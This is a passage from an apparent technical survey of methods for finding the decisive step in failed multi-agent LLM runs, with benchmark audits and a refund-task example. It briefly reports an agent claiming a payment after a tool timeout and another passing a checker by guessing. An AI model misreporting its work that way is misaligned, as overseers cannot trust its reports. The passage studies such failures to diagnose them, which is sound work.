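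Suppose a team reruns the refund task five times. Four of the six runs, including the original, fail in the same way. One run succeeds because the lookup agent opens the current policy page immediately, and another succeeds because the reviewer notices the old page and sends the lookup agent back. No action occurs twice in the same run, so α is 1.

| Action in the original run | Failed runs with it (of 4) | Successful runs with it (of 2) | K | β | γ | S |
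|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup agent opens the order | 4 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| Lookup agent uses the old policy page | 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 2.28 |
| Reviewer approves the outdated amount | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 2.62 |
| Payment agent pays the approved amount | 4 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.33 |

K alone ranks the reviewer's approval first, as inevitability does. The full score ranks the payment first because paying is all the payment agent ever does, even though that agent did nothing wrong. Repetition has an even stronger effect, with an action that occurs twice in the failed run having an α of 7.6.

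The additional factors nevertheless helped on Who&When. The full score picked the right action in 29.3% of the failures, compared with 21.2% for K alone. Ge and colleagues included α because agents often retry a mistaken action, and most of the gain came from the long logs, where agents have more room to retry. FAMAS named the right agent in 57.6% of cases. Its action figures are not strictly comparable with figures for exact steps, because one merged action can cover several steps.

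FAMAS took 105 minutes on average for each diagnosis, so a thousand would take 73 days on one machine. It also needs some of the reruns to succeed, because if they all fail, every action that occurs in all the runs has a K of 1, including the harmless ones. An agent that fails a task 95% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 reruns. FAMAS therefore works best on the intermittent failures that a strict clean-up would have discarded.

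### Models trained to find the step

A model can also learn attribution from examples, but it needs many failures with known decisive steps. According to Jin and colleagues, AgenTracer produces these in two ways. It corrects steps in failed runs and replays the runs to see which correction leads to success, and it inserts errors at known places in other runs. It then uses reinforcement learning on these examples to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The model found the decisive step in 37.3% of the short Who&When logs and 20.7% of the long ones. These results were well above the prompting results of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6 has since exceeded both with a plain prompt.

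Such a model works better the more closely its training failures resemble the ones it has to diagnose. Jin and colleagues' own system, ReCast, trains a small network on the *hidden states* of Qwen3.5-27B, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a text. After training on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, ReCast reached 45.4% on the short Who&When logs and 33.3% on the long ones. On two other benchmarks, where it was trained on runs from the same benchmark, it reached 84.1% and 91.4%. These benchmarks may also be easier, since a random guess was right 25.7% of the time on the one where ReCast reached 91.4%.

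A team that wants a tracer for its own agent should therefore train it on that agent's failures. Labelling 1,496 failures by hand at the pace of the Who&When annotators would take about 685 hours.

### Reading a model's internal states

Two studies from October 2026 try to get better results from the judge model itself. Zheng and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from the hidden state for each step whether that step is the decisive one. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short logs and 28.6% of the long ones, compared with 14.3% and 7.1% for the best of three prompts.

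They then tried to get the model to state the right answer itself, using a procedure they call *grafting*. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the text it draws on, focus on the decisive step more often than others. Other heads most influence the answer the model writes. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and pushes the second group towards the winning step. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on the short logs to 30.2%.

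Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain the right answer but fail to output it. That may be true, but they used labelled runs to fit the probe and choose the heads, while they gave the prompted model no examples. Some of the gap between the probe and the prompted model could come from what the probe learned from the labels.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that uses failed runs without step labels to give each step an error score. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so a model's hidden states for a collection of failed runs mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP finds the directions in which these states vary most and keeps a band of them, leaving out those that mostly reflect writing style or noise. Steps that match the band poorly get a high error score.

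Later steps often look worse than the mistake that caused them, so SOAP also passes some of their score back to the steps they depend on. It takes these dependencies from the model's attention, which shows how much each step draws on the ones before it:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + c \cdot \frac{\sum_{t > i} w_{i,t}\, S_t}{\sum_{t > i} w_{i,t}}$$

S_i is the error score of step i, w_{i,t} is how much the later step t depends on step i, and c sets how much of the score to pass back.

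Suppose the four steps of the refund run have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, so the wrong payment at step 4 looks the most suspicious. Step 3 depends on steps 1 and 2 with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Step 4 depends on steps 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With c at 0.6, the scores become 0.50, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.60, and step 2 ranks first.

With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short logs and 34.5% of the long ones. It does use some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose the band of directions and other settings on a labeled fifth of the logs. Before any scores were passed back, SOAP found 39.2% of the decisive steps in the short logs with the chosen band and 12.2% with all directions. On the long logs, the choice made little difference (33.3% and 31.0%).

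The table compares the step accuracy of the main methods on Who&When.

| Method | Tested by | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 | Qi and colleagues | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |
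| Rule checks (AgentRx) | Qi and colleagues | 41.3% | 25.9% |
| Repeated runs (FAMAS), merged actions | Ge and colleagues | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| Trained tracer (AgenTracer) | Its developers | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Trained on hidden states (ReCast) | Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Linear probe, Qwen 2.5 7B | Zheng and colleagues | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |

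The studies used different test logs, with at most 58 long ones, so a gap of a few points means little. None of the specialised methods is clearly better than prompting a strong model. SOAP and the probe come close with much smaller models that a team can run on its own machines, which matters when there are thousands of logs to read.

### What the log has to contain

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of its failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. In the refund task, suppose the lookup agent's search returns only five results and the agent reports that the order does not exist. It may have overlooked a line mentioning a second page, or the harness may have removed that line before the agent saw it. The agent's message is the same either way, so the log doesn't show whether the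 agent or the harness was at fault.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems: Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but they treat its planning, coordination and tool use as separate components. For each step, the benchmark records the full input as well as the output. It also includes metadata, such as the agents' configuration and the system's design, and a working copy of the system. To measure what this information adds, they removed parts of it and had an LLM agent search what remained for the responsible agent and step.

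| Information available to the judge | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Adding inputs and metadata together helps more than the sum of their separate gains. Giving the judge full records instead of only outputs raised step accuracy by 13 points, a reported 76% improvement. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised it further, to 33%. The judge models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher.

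Early errors were the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the log, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. Most of the decisive steps in this system are early.

Annotators don't always agree on the responsible agent or step, which limits how accurate any judge can appear. Before discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Qi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91 for the decisive step in customer-service runs that average 29 steps, and 0.67 in the 120-step coding runs.

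### From step labels to groups

Failures are better grouped by what happened at the faulty step than by its number, since the same mistake may occur at step 4 in one run and step 31 in another. For each error, TrajDebug quotes the agent's wrong claim or action and the passage it contradicts, such as an instruction or a tool's output. It uses these pairs to recognise repeated signs of one error within a run, and a team could also use them to compare runs. In the eight refund failures from the first section, the payment tool timed out in runs 6, 7 and 8, but only in run 8 did the agent contradict the timeout message, by reporting a payment. Comparing the contradictions would separate run 8 from the other two, which grouping by trigger did not do.

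The located step should be only one of the inputs to the grouping. If the judge is 41% accurate and its mistakes are independent, it would find the right step for both of two failures with the same cause only 17% of the time. Grouping failures only when their steps match would therefore separate many that share a cause and overcount weaknesses. It is safer to add the step's content to each failure's explanation before computing its similarity to others.

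Totals over many runs are more reliable than individual labels. On the Magentic-One logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified WebSurfer, the agent that browses the web, as the one most often responsible. This can help a manager decide where to assign engineers, but one agent can have many weaknesses. More runs don't correct a judge that repeats the same mistake. In an example from Ge and colleagues, the judge attributed a failure to a step that displayed "file not found", although the cause was a badly worded web search much earlier. A judge that always made this mistake would blame the agent that reads files in every similar run.

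Asking for several candidate steps instead of one also helps. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent logs, ReCast ranked the annotated step first in 36% of cases and among its top five in 78%. Half of these logs have 13 steps or fewer, so five candidates can cover a large part of a log, but five is few enough to test each by replaying the run.

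## What attribution benchmarks measure

The accuracies in the previous section measure how often a tool names the step that a benchmark labels as decisive. They are evidence of diagnosis only if no easier method scores as high. Two audits from 2026 found several easier methods. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested rules that use only the length of a run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) also tested predictors that use one step at a time or only the names of the agents.

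### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated airline or retail customer and a program checks the database at the end. They compared several attribution methods with a rule that always names the last step of the run.

| Agent | Tasks | Failed runs | Last-step rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retail | 110 | 96% |
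| Llama 3.1 8B | Airline | 34 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Airline | 39 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Airline | 27 | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Airline | 47 | 15% |

On the three Llama sets, the rule beat every other method tested, including a GPT-4o judge that read the whole run. Some of its successes are trivial, since 14 of the 34 airline failures in the second row have only one step, but most result from how the benchmark assigns labels.

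### Omissions and harmful actions

A program calculates the labels. For each point in a failed run, it applies the correct actions to the database as it stood then. The decisive step is the agent's first action after which the correct actions no longer produce the correct database. This is close to Chen and colleagues' point-of-no-return definition.

A failure with such a step is a *harmful action*. In an *omission*, the agent stops too early, but the correct result is still possible. Of the eight refund failures in the first section, runs 1 to 3 are harmful actions because the agent paid a wrong amount. Runs 4 to 8 are omissions because no money moved and the right refund would still have worked.

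An omission has no decisive step under this definition, so Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up. This point, either the handover to a human or the last tool call, is usually at or near the end of the run, so the last-step rule succeeds because of a labelling convention. They also scored positional rules on 38 failures whose decisive step the program had confirmed. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time and a random guess 42.5%. Both figures are high because many of these runs are very short. With 38 runs, the best rule's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%.

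The convention also explains part of the judges' poor results. In the 32 longer failures of the 70B agent, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times, as an engineer looking for an early cause would, and matched the label only 6 times. When the researchers told another judge, Mistral Small 24B, that omissions are labeled at the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

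Naagarajan and Streif attribute the low score on the Qwen runs to harmful actions, but these account for only 15 of the 47 failures. The rule was right in only about 7 runs, so it must also have missed at least 25 of the 32 omissions. Perhaps the Qwen agent often kept talking to the customer after its last tool call, which would put the label before the end of the run.

### How many failures have a verifiable decisive step

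In a larger set of 596 failures by Llama 3.1 8B, only 66 (11.1%) had a decisive step that the program could verify. The share was 36.4% on the airline tasks and 2.3% on the retail tasks. It also varied by agent on the same airline tasks, from 35.3% for one set of Llama 8B runs to 0% for Mistral 24B.

The highest share, 87.4%, came from GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. This may be because a stronger agent gets far enough to do damage where a weaker one gives up, but the tasks and the checking method also differed. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% when the program applied the reference repair and reran the tests, and 52.4% when it checked only whether the reference patch still applied to the changed files.

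The other 89% of the 596 failures may still be diagnosable, because the figure covers only decisive steps that leave the database beyond repair. In run 4 of the refund example, the agent read one page of results and told the customer that the order did not exist. No step in that run was irreversible, but reading the next page would have fixed the run, so it has a decisive step under the definition from Zhang and colleagues.

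### Subtracting the best positional rule

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a tool's *positional lift*, its accuracy minus that of the best rule that reads nothing:

$$L = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{tool}) - \max\{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{first}),\ \mathrm{Acc}(\text{middle}),\ \mathrm{Acc}(\text{last})\}$$

When three rules are compared on a small sample, the best score is partly due to luck. To account for this, the rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, and the scores are averaged over many such splits. A test then checks whether the improvement could be due to chance.

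Suppose a team has 100 failed refund runs of ten steps each. Sixty failed by omission and have the label on the last step. The other forty failed through harmful actions and have labels on earlier steps, six of them on the middle step. The team compares two judges.

| | Last-step rule | Middle-step rule | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on 60 omissions | 60 | 0 | 58 | 30 |
| Correct on 40 harmful actions | 0 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
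| Accuracy on all 100 | 60% | 6% | 64% | 56% |
| Positional lift | 0 | | +4 points | −4 points |

Judge A's 64% is only 4 points above the score of a rule that reads nothing. Judge A beats the rule on 6 runs and loses to it on 2, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 29% of the time. Judge B has a negative lift but may be the better tool. On the harmful actions alone, judge B is right in 65% of runs and the best positional rule in 15%, a lift of 50 points. A negative lift therefore doesn't prove that a tool lacks skill, and a team should calculate the lift separately for omissions and harmful actions.

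ProcessBench is a set of maths solutions in which the label marks the first wrong step. The positional rules do little better than chance on it, and two small judge models scored 9 to 33 points higher than the best rule. The correction therefore gives credit to tools that read the content.

### What remains of the Who&When scores

Zhang and colleagues compared their prompts with random guessing, and *StepFinder* (2026) does the same for a trained attribution model. Random guessing is a weak baseline when errors cluster at certain positions. According to Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, StepFinder's scoring includes a *position prior*, a built-in preference for some positions over others. Such a model could beat random guessing partly by learning where the labels usually fall.

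Naagarajan and Streif applied their correction to published results on Who&When. They also tried a stricter rule that always names the same step number. This rule works best with the second step on the short logs and the ninth on the long ones.

| Method | 126 short logs | 58 long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best of first, middle and last step | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| Best fixed step number | 26.0% | 13.4% |
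| Best original prompt from 2025 | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| CHIEF | | 29.3% |

The last four rows show specialised attribution systems. On the short logs, CORRECT, AgenTracer and RAFFLES clearly beat the best of the three simple rules and also beat the fixed step number. On the long logs, only RAFFLES and CHIEF clearly beat the simple rules. On the short logs, the best original prompt does no better than always naming the second step, and on the long logs it does worse than always naming the last step.

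The 12.0% for a random guess is lower than the 19.1% that Zhang and colleagues reported. The short logs average 8.7 steps, which fits the lower figure. Their step-by-step prompt scored 15.3% without being given the correct answer, so it may have beaten chance.

Current models beat a rule that always guesses the same step number. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21 points above the best such rule on the short logs and 14 points above it on the long ones. That rule is still roughly half as accurate as the model, without reading the logs.

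### Cues that error injection leaves behind

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so some benchmarks create failures by *error injection*. Who&When Pro takes an agent's run, changes the prompt at one step by adding an instruction that causes a mistake, and lets the agent continue from there. The faulty step is then known without annotation, but the injection can leave traces that a judge can learn to spot.

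Xu and Gao found such a trace in 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. Each run has 30 steps, and the agent normally writes down its reasoning before it acts. After the injected error, the resumed steps contain no reasoning. The last step with reasoning is the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs, so a program can find the error without interpreting the text.

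To see whether judges learn this cue, the researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion), on the ALFAgent labels. They trained each model twice and tested it on tasks outside its training data. All four judges found the faulty step in at least 99.7% of runs, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without training on these labels.

They then had another model write a plausible sentence of reasoning for every step after the error. The error stayed at the same step, but the reasoning now continued to step 30.

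| Judge | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 1.5 billion parameters | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untrained | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained ones lost at most 9. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points on the same test, so the added text alone does little harm. Few of the trained judges' answers moved to step 30, and most of their new wrong answers were other steps after the error. Checking only whether the answers follow the cue to its new place would therefore have missed the problem.

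The untrained judges scored lower, but their judgments look more like diagnosis. Without the agent's reasoning text, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 15.1%, so it uses that text. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step changed its accuracy by only 1.4 points, which suggests it doesn't depend on particular phrases.

The wording of the faulty step is another cue. Xu and Gao trained a word-counting classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step. It found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents. In one run, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. A person would have to compare the two steps to notice the mistake, but the classifier picked the faulty step without doing so. Some injected errors may be obvious from the step alone, as when the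 agent argues that a CD will do instead of a cellphone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests cannot separate obvious mistakes from traces left by the injection.

### Injected and natural failures

AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes injected errors with natural failures, which agents produced unprompted. Its test set has 108 injected and 55 natural failures. Xu and Gao compared four untrained judges with two trained classifiers, one that counts the words in a single turn and one that reads the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. The table shows both classifiers and two of the judges.

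| Method | Injected | Natural | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Hidden-state classifier | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each get 82 failures right, but only 36 of those failures are the same. The hidden-state classifier ranks first only when injected failures make up more than 63.0% of the test, and they make up 66.3% of the released version. With equal shares of injected and natural failures, DeepSeek V4 Pro would lead by 4.9 points, and on natural failures alone it would lead by 23.6. The 63.0% threshold is uncertain, with an interval from 38% to 92%.

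The type of task may explain some of the gap, because every coding failure in the test is injected. Among the 68 failures on agentic tasks, the classifiers' advantage on injected errors shrinks to 8.5 points for one and 12.5 for the other, and neither is distinguishable from zero. But on the 46 natural failures in that group, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge still beat the hidden-state classifier by 21.7 points. The failures a team collects from its own agent are all natural, so scores on injected errors are a poor guide to choosing a tool.

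### Blaming every agent

In Aegis, the third benchmark in the audit, the task is to name every faulty agent in a conversation, and there can be more than one. Its usual score, micro-F1, combines *precision* (the share of blamed agents that are at fault) with *recall* (the share of faulty agents that are blamed). If one of four agents is at fault, blaming all four gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 25% and an F1 of 40%.

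On 600 conversations, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on F1 and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, a statistical tie. When they counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming everyone scored 1.5%. Mismatched capital letters and stray spaces in names account for part of the tie on F1. After correcting for them, GPT-4.1 led by 4.3 points on F1 and 19.5 points on exact answers. An engineer has to investigate each agent that a tool names, so F1 understates the harm of false accusations.

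### Is one correct answer enough?

Every score so far counts only the benchmark's label as correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have several correct answers. Three experts separately read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another might accept either order. The paper ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them instead of choosing one label.

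Other data also suggest that a single label is often a choice among several candidates. Naagarajan and Streif counted the errors in 143 annotated runs from TRAIL and found more than one in 81.1% of them, with an average of four. Jin and colleagues labelled their 1,496 training failures by having GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on the faulty step. All the valid votes agreed in 766 cases (51%), two of the three agreed in another 346, and the remaining 384 needed manual review. A tool trained on these labels learns mostly to predict which step other judges would choose.

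How much annotators disagree depends on their instructions. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on which kind of cause to prefer. Chen and colleagues narrow the choice by blaming the agent that missed an error it was supposed to catch, but someone else could defend a different rule.

In and colleagues also conclude that LLMs appear bad at attribution only because earlier benchmarks accept a single answer. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers closely matched the experts' views. This conclusion probably overstates the models' ability. In the ALFAgent runs, the researchers know which step they tampered with, and GPT-4.1 still missed it in 41% of cases. Most of its wrong answers pointed to a step after the error, by a median of eight steps, and these are hard to defend as other valid views. Scoring against several accepted steps also needs a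 penalty for naming too many, or it will reward tools that flag everything, as micro-F1 does on Aegis.

### Checks to run on one's own failures

A published score says little about how a tool will do on a particular team's failures. A team can find out with about 100 of its own, using the following procedure:

1. Have two people label the faulty step in each run before they see the tool's answers, and mark each run as an omission or a harmful action.
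2. Score the rules that always name the first, middle or last step, or one fixed step number.
3. Compare the tool with the best rule on the same runs. Count the runs that only the tool gets right and those that only the rule gets right.
4. Add harmless text after the error, such as a polite closing message, and run the tool again. Its answer should stay the same.
5. If the tool names several agents or steps, count the wrong ones.

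Step 3 needs both the number of errors a method finds that the baseline misses and the number it misses that the baseline finds. On 168 runs of a video agent, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 located 27 of the 45 errors that the last-step rule missed. It also missed 39 errors that the rule found, so its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower overall.

With 100 runs, this comparison can detect only large differences. Suppose the best rule is right on 25 runs and the tool on 45, with 15 in common. The tool alone is right on 30 runs and the rule alone on 10, a gap that would almost never occur by chance. If the tool is right on only 32 runs, with the same 15 in common, it alone is right on 17 and the rule alone on 10. A gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

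### Failures without a single decisive step

When an agent fails by omitting an action, recording the missing action is more useful than recording a step number. In the refund example, the give-up convention would label runs 4 to 7 at or near the end, where the agent stopped trying. Grouping by that label would combine the shortened result list with the payment timeout. Recording "did not open the next page" for runs 4 and 5 and "did not retry the payment" for runs 6 and 7 separates the two weaknesses.

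Omissions can make up most of a set of failures, so how they are labeled affects the count of distinct weaknesses. In the set of 596 failures, 530 had no verifiable decisive step. A team that grouped them by the conventional label would get one large group of runs in which the agent gave up, and could mistake many weaknesses for one.

When a run has several plausible faulty steps, the team can keep them all, along with the share of annotators who chose each. The run then belongs in one group for each step, so the group sizes add up to more than the number of failed runs. Steps that every annotator marked are the best to investigate first.

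## Finding the decisive step by replaying the run

Reading a log can narrow a failure down to a few suspect steps. Finding out whether correcting one of them would have saved the run requires a *replay*, in which an engineer returns to that step, corrects it and lets the agent continue. A replay takes more compute than reading the log, but it shows whether the correction changes the outcome instead of relying on an annotator's opinion.

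### Replaying with a correction and with a placebo

Canale and Soulis use replay to score models that diagnose failures. Each model reads a whole failed run and learns that it failed, but not why. It then names one step and one replacement action, and a program tests the answer:

1. The program restarts the environment and repeats the agent's recorded actions up to the chosen step. It checks that every tool response matches the recorded one byte for byte.
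2. It executes the replacement action and shows the agent the result.
3. The same agent, with the same settings, continues alone until it finishes or runs out of steps. The program does this five times.
4. It repeats the whole test with the agent's original action, which is the placebo replay.

The program discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action, so that the diagnosing model cannot send instructions to the agent. The score, which Canale and Soulis call *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates:

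$$\text{causal repair} = 100 \times \frac{c - p}{k}$$

Here c is the number of continuations that pass the checker after the correction, p is the number that pass after the placebo, and k is the number of continuations of each kind. The result is in percentage points.

In one of their examples, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 44 steps to handle a customer's claim for late deliveries. It issued several refunds and sent an email, and the checker found fault only with the email. The 13 diagnosing models proposed these corrections:

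| Correction | Models | Successes with correction | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

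The score in the first row is 100% minus 20%, or +80 points. The last correction changed a refund that was already right, so the agent failed in every replay. Without that correction, it succeeded in three replays out of five from the same point.

With only five replays, a difference of four successes is just large enough to be unlikely by chance on a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test), but a difference of three is not. The +60 scores in the table are therefore weak evidence for those particular corrections, although an average over many failures is much more reliable.

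The placebo is necessary because agents often recover by themselves, and those recoveries would otherwise be credited to the correction. In Canale and Soulis's uncorrected replays from random steps, the agent recovered 27.7% of the time. *MASIF* (2026), a study of faulty steps in multi-agent systems, found that corrections clearly helped more than a placebo in four of seven configurations. In a configuration that solves maths problems, 42.1% of the failed runs recovered with the placebo alone, and correction did not clearly do better.

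### How often current models find a working correction

Canale and Soulis tested the 13 models on the 62 failures that passed their calibration. The runs average 66 steps, and the longest has 152. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant.

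The ranking is little help in choosing a model. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and raising it for Haiku 5.5 added 15.2 points, most of the gap between last place and first. The same model can also give different answers on a second attempt. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time, and its two scores for the same failure differed by an average of 21 points.

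The next table pools the models' answers by the position of the step they chose.

| Position of the chosen step | Answers | Success with placebo | Success with correction | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 62 | 19% | 66% | +47.1 |
| Second quarter | 50 | 5% | 40% | +35.6 |
| Third quarter | 206 | 2% | 29% | +26.8 |
| Last quarter, before the final step | 357 | 9% | 48% | +38.5 |
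| Final step | 117 | 0% | 90% | +90.4 |

Corrections at the final step did best because the models chose it mainly when the agent had left out one action at the end. But the final step is not a good default. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to choose it for every failure, the model's causal repair fell 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1, even though always naming the last step does well on some labelled benchmarks. The model still kept more than half of its usual score, because one more refund or email can often save an agent that is about to finish.

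Replay also ranks the models differently from a benchmark that counts agreement with a label. For each failure, Canale and Soulis used the step that the other models chose most often as a stand-in for the label. GPT-6 Astra chose that step in 87% of failures, more than any other model, but came eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and causal repair was only 0.43.

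Part of that mismatch is noise. When the researchers split the failures into random halves and ranked the models by causal repair on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.47, so neither could match another measure closely. On individual failures, the popular step was a good place to intervene. Causal repair was +48.1 for models that chose it and +30.5 for models that chose another step.

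### A repairable step is not always the cause

A high causal repair score means the run could still have succeeded from the chosen step if the agent had taken the replacement action, but the agent may have made the mistake much earlier. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or pay the right amount at step 40 can repair the run, and the replay gives either correction full credit if the agent then succeeds.

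The two corrections are not equally useful for repairing the agent. At step 40, the diagnosing model worked out the right amount itself, and it won't be there for the next customer. At step 5, the replacement only made the agent do something that an instruction could also make it do. An engineer who wants the earliest decisive step, as Zhang and colleagues define it, therefore has to test earlier steps even after a later correction has worked.

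A failed replay is weaker evidence than a successful one, because correcting one of several independent errors can leave the run failing. The average causal repair was +13.4 for failures in which the checker found three or more kinds of violation, compared with +73.5 for failures with only a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

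Sometimes the agent passes a rerun even though nothing was repaired. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agent didn't find the weather records in the failed run or in a rerun, but in the rerun it guessed 30% from general knowledge and the checker accepted the answer. Counting successes would classify this failure as repaired, but comparing the evidence the agent used before and after the correction would show that the weakness remained.

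Replaying a run with a corrected action also doesn't show why the agent erred. In run 4 of the refund example, replacing the agent's report with a request for the next page of results would probably save the run, whether the agent had overlooked the notice of a second page or the harness had removed it. To tell these causes apart, an engineer can change the agent's input instead of its action. If the engineer restores a missing notice and the agent then opens the next page by itself, the fault lies in the harness.

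Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on the agent's history should run this kind of test. They describe four edits:

- repairing an earlier error in the history;
- presenting the same text as coming from someone else, for example a tool instead of the agent;
- replacing part of the history with neutral text of the same length;
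- inserting an error where there was none.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested the effect of changing where a wrong claim appeared to come from. Models corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. An engineer who found that pattern would know that the agent could recognise the error. Replaying the run with a corrected action would not show this.

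Such edits have to match the actual state of the world. If the history shows that the agent paid the right refund but the database contains the wrong one, the agent is in a situation that could never arise in practice. If an error changed something outside the conversation, the replay has to start before the error, or the repair has to correct both the history and the outside state.

### Letting the agent decide again

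Correcting a step requires knowing the right action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead treats the run as a causal model and measures how much the outcome depends on each step. At step k, the agent sees a state s_k, which contains its instructions, its tools and all messages so far. It samples an action a_k from the probabilities its language model assigns in that state, and the environment returns an observation o_k. The run ends with an outcome score y. An intervention changes one of these variables and lets the rest of the run proceed from there.

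The basic intervention is *resampling*, in which the same agent makes the decision at step k again, with no guidance, and continues. Repeating this many times gives a failure rate. The effect of the step is how far this rate falls below the failure rate of the original run. Other interventions force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from step k onwards. A search for minimal repairs, as in *CausalFlow* (2026), also replaces a step and reruns the later ones, but it looks for a replacement that turns the failure into a success.

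In the four-step refund run from the section on logs, the reviewer missed the lookup agent's mistake. To see how resampling works on this run, suppose the lookup agent makes that mistake 30% of the time, the reviewer misses it 30% of the time, and the customer gets the wrong amount only if both happen.

| Step | Failure rate after resampling | Effect | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup agent opens the order | 9% | 91 points | 0 |
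| 2. Lookup agent uses the old policy page | 9% | 91 points | 45.5 |
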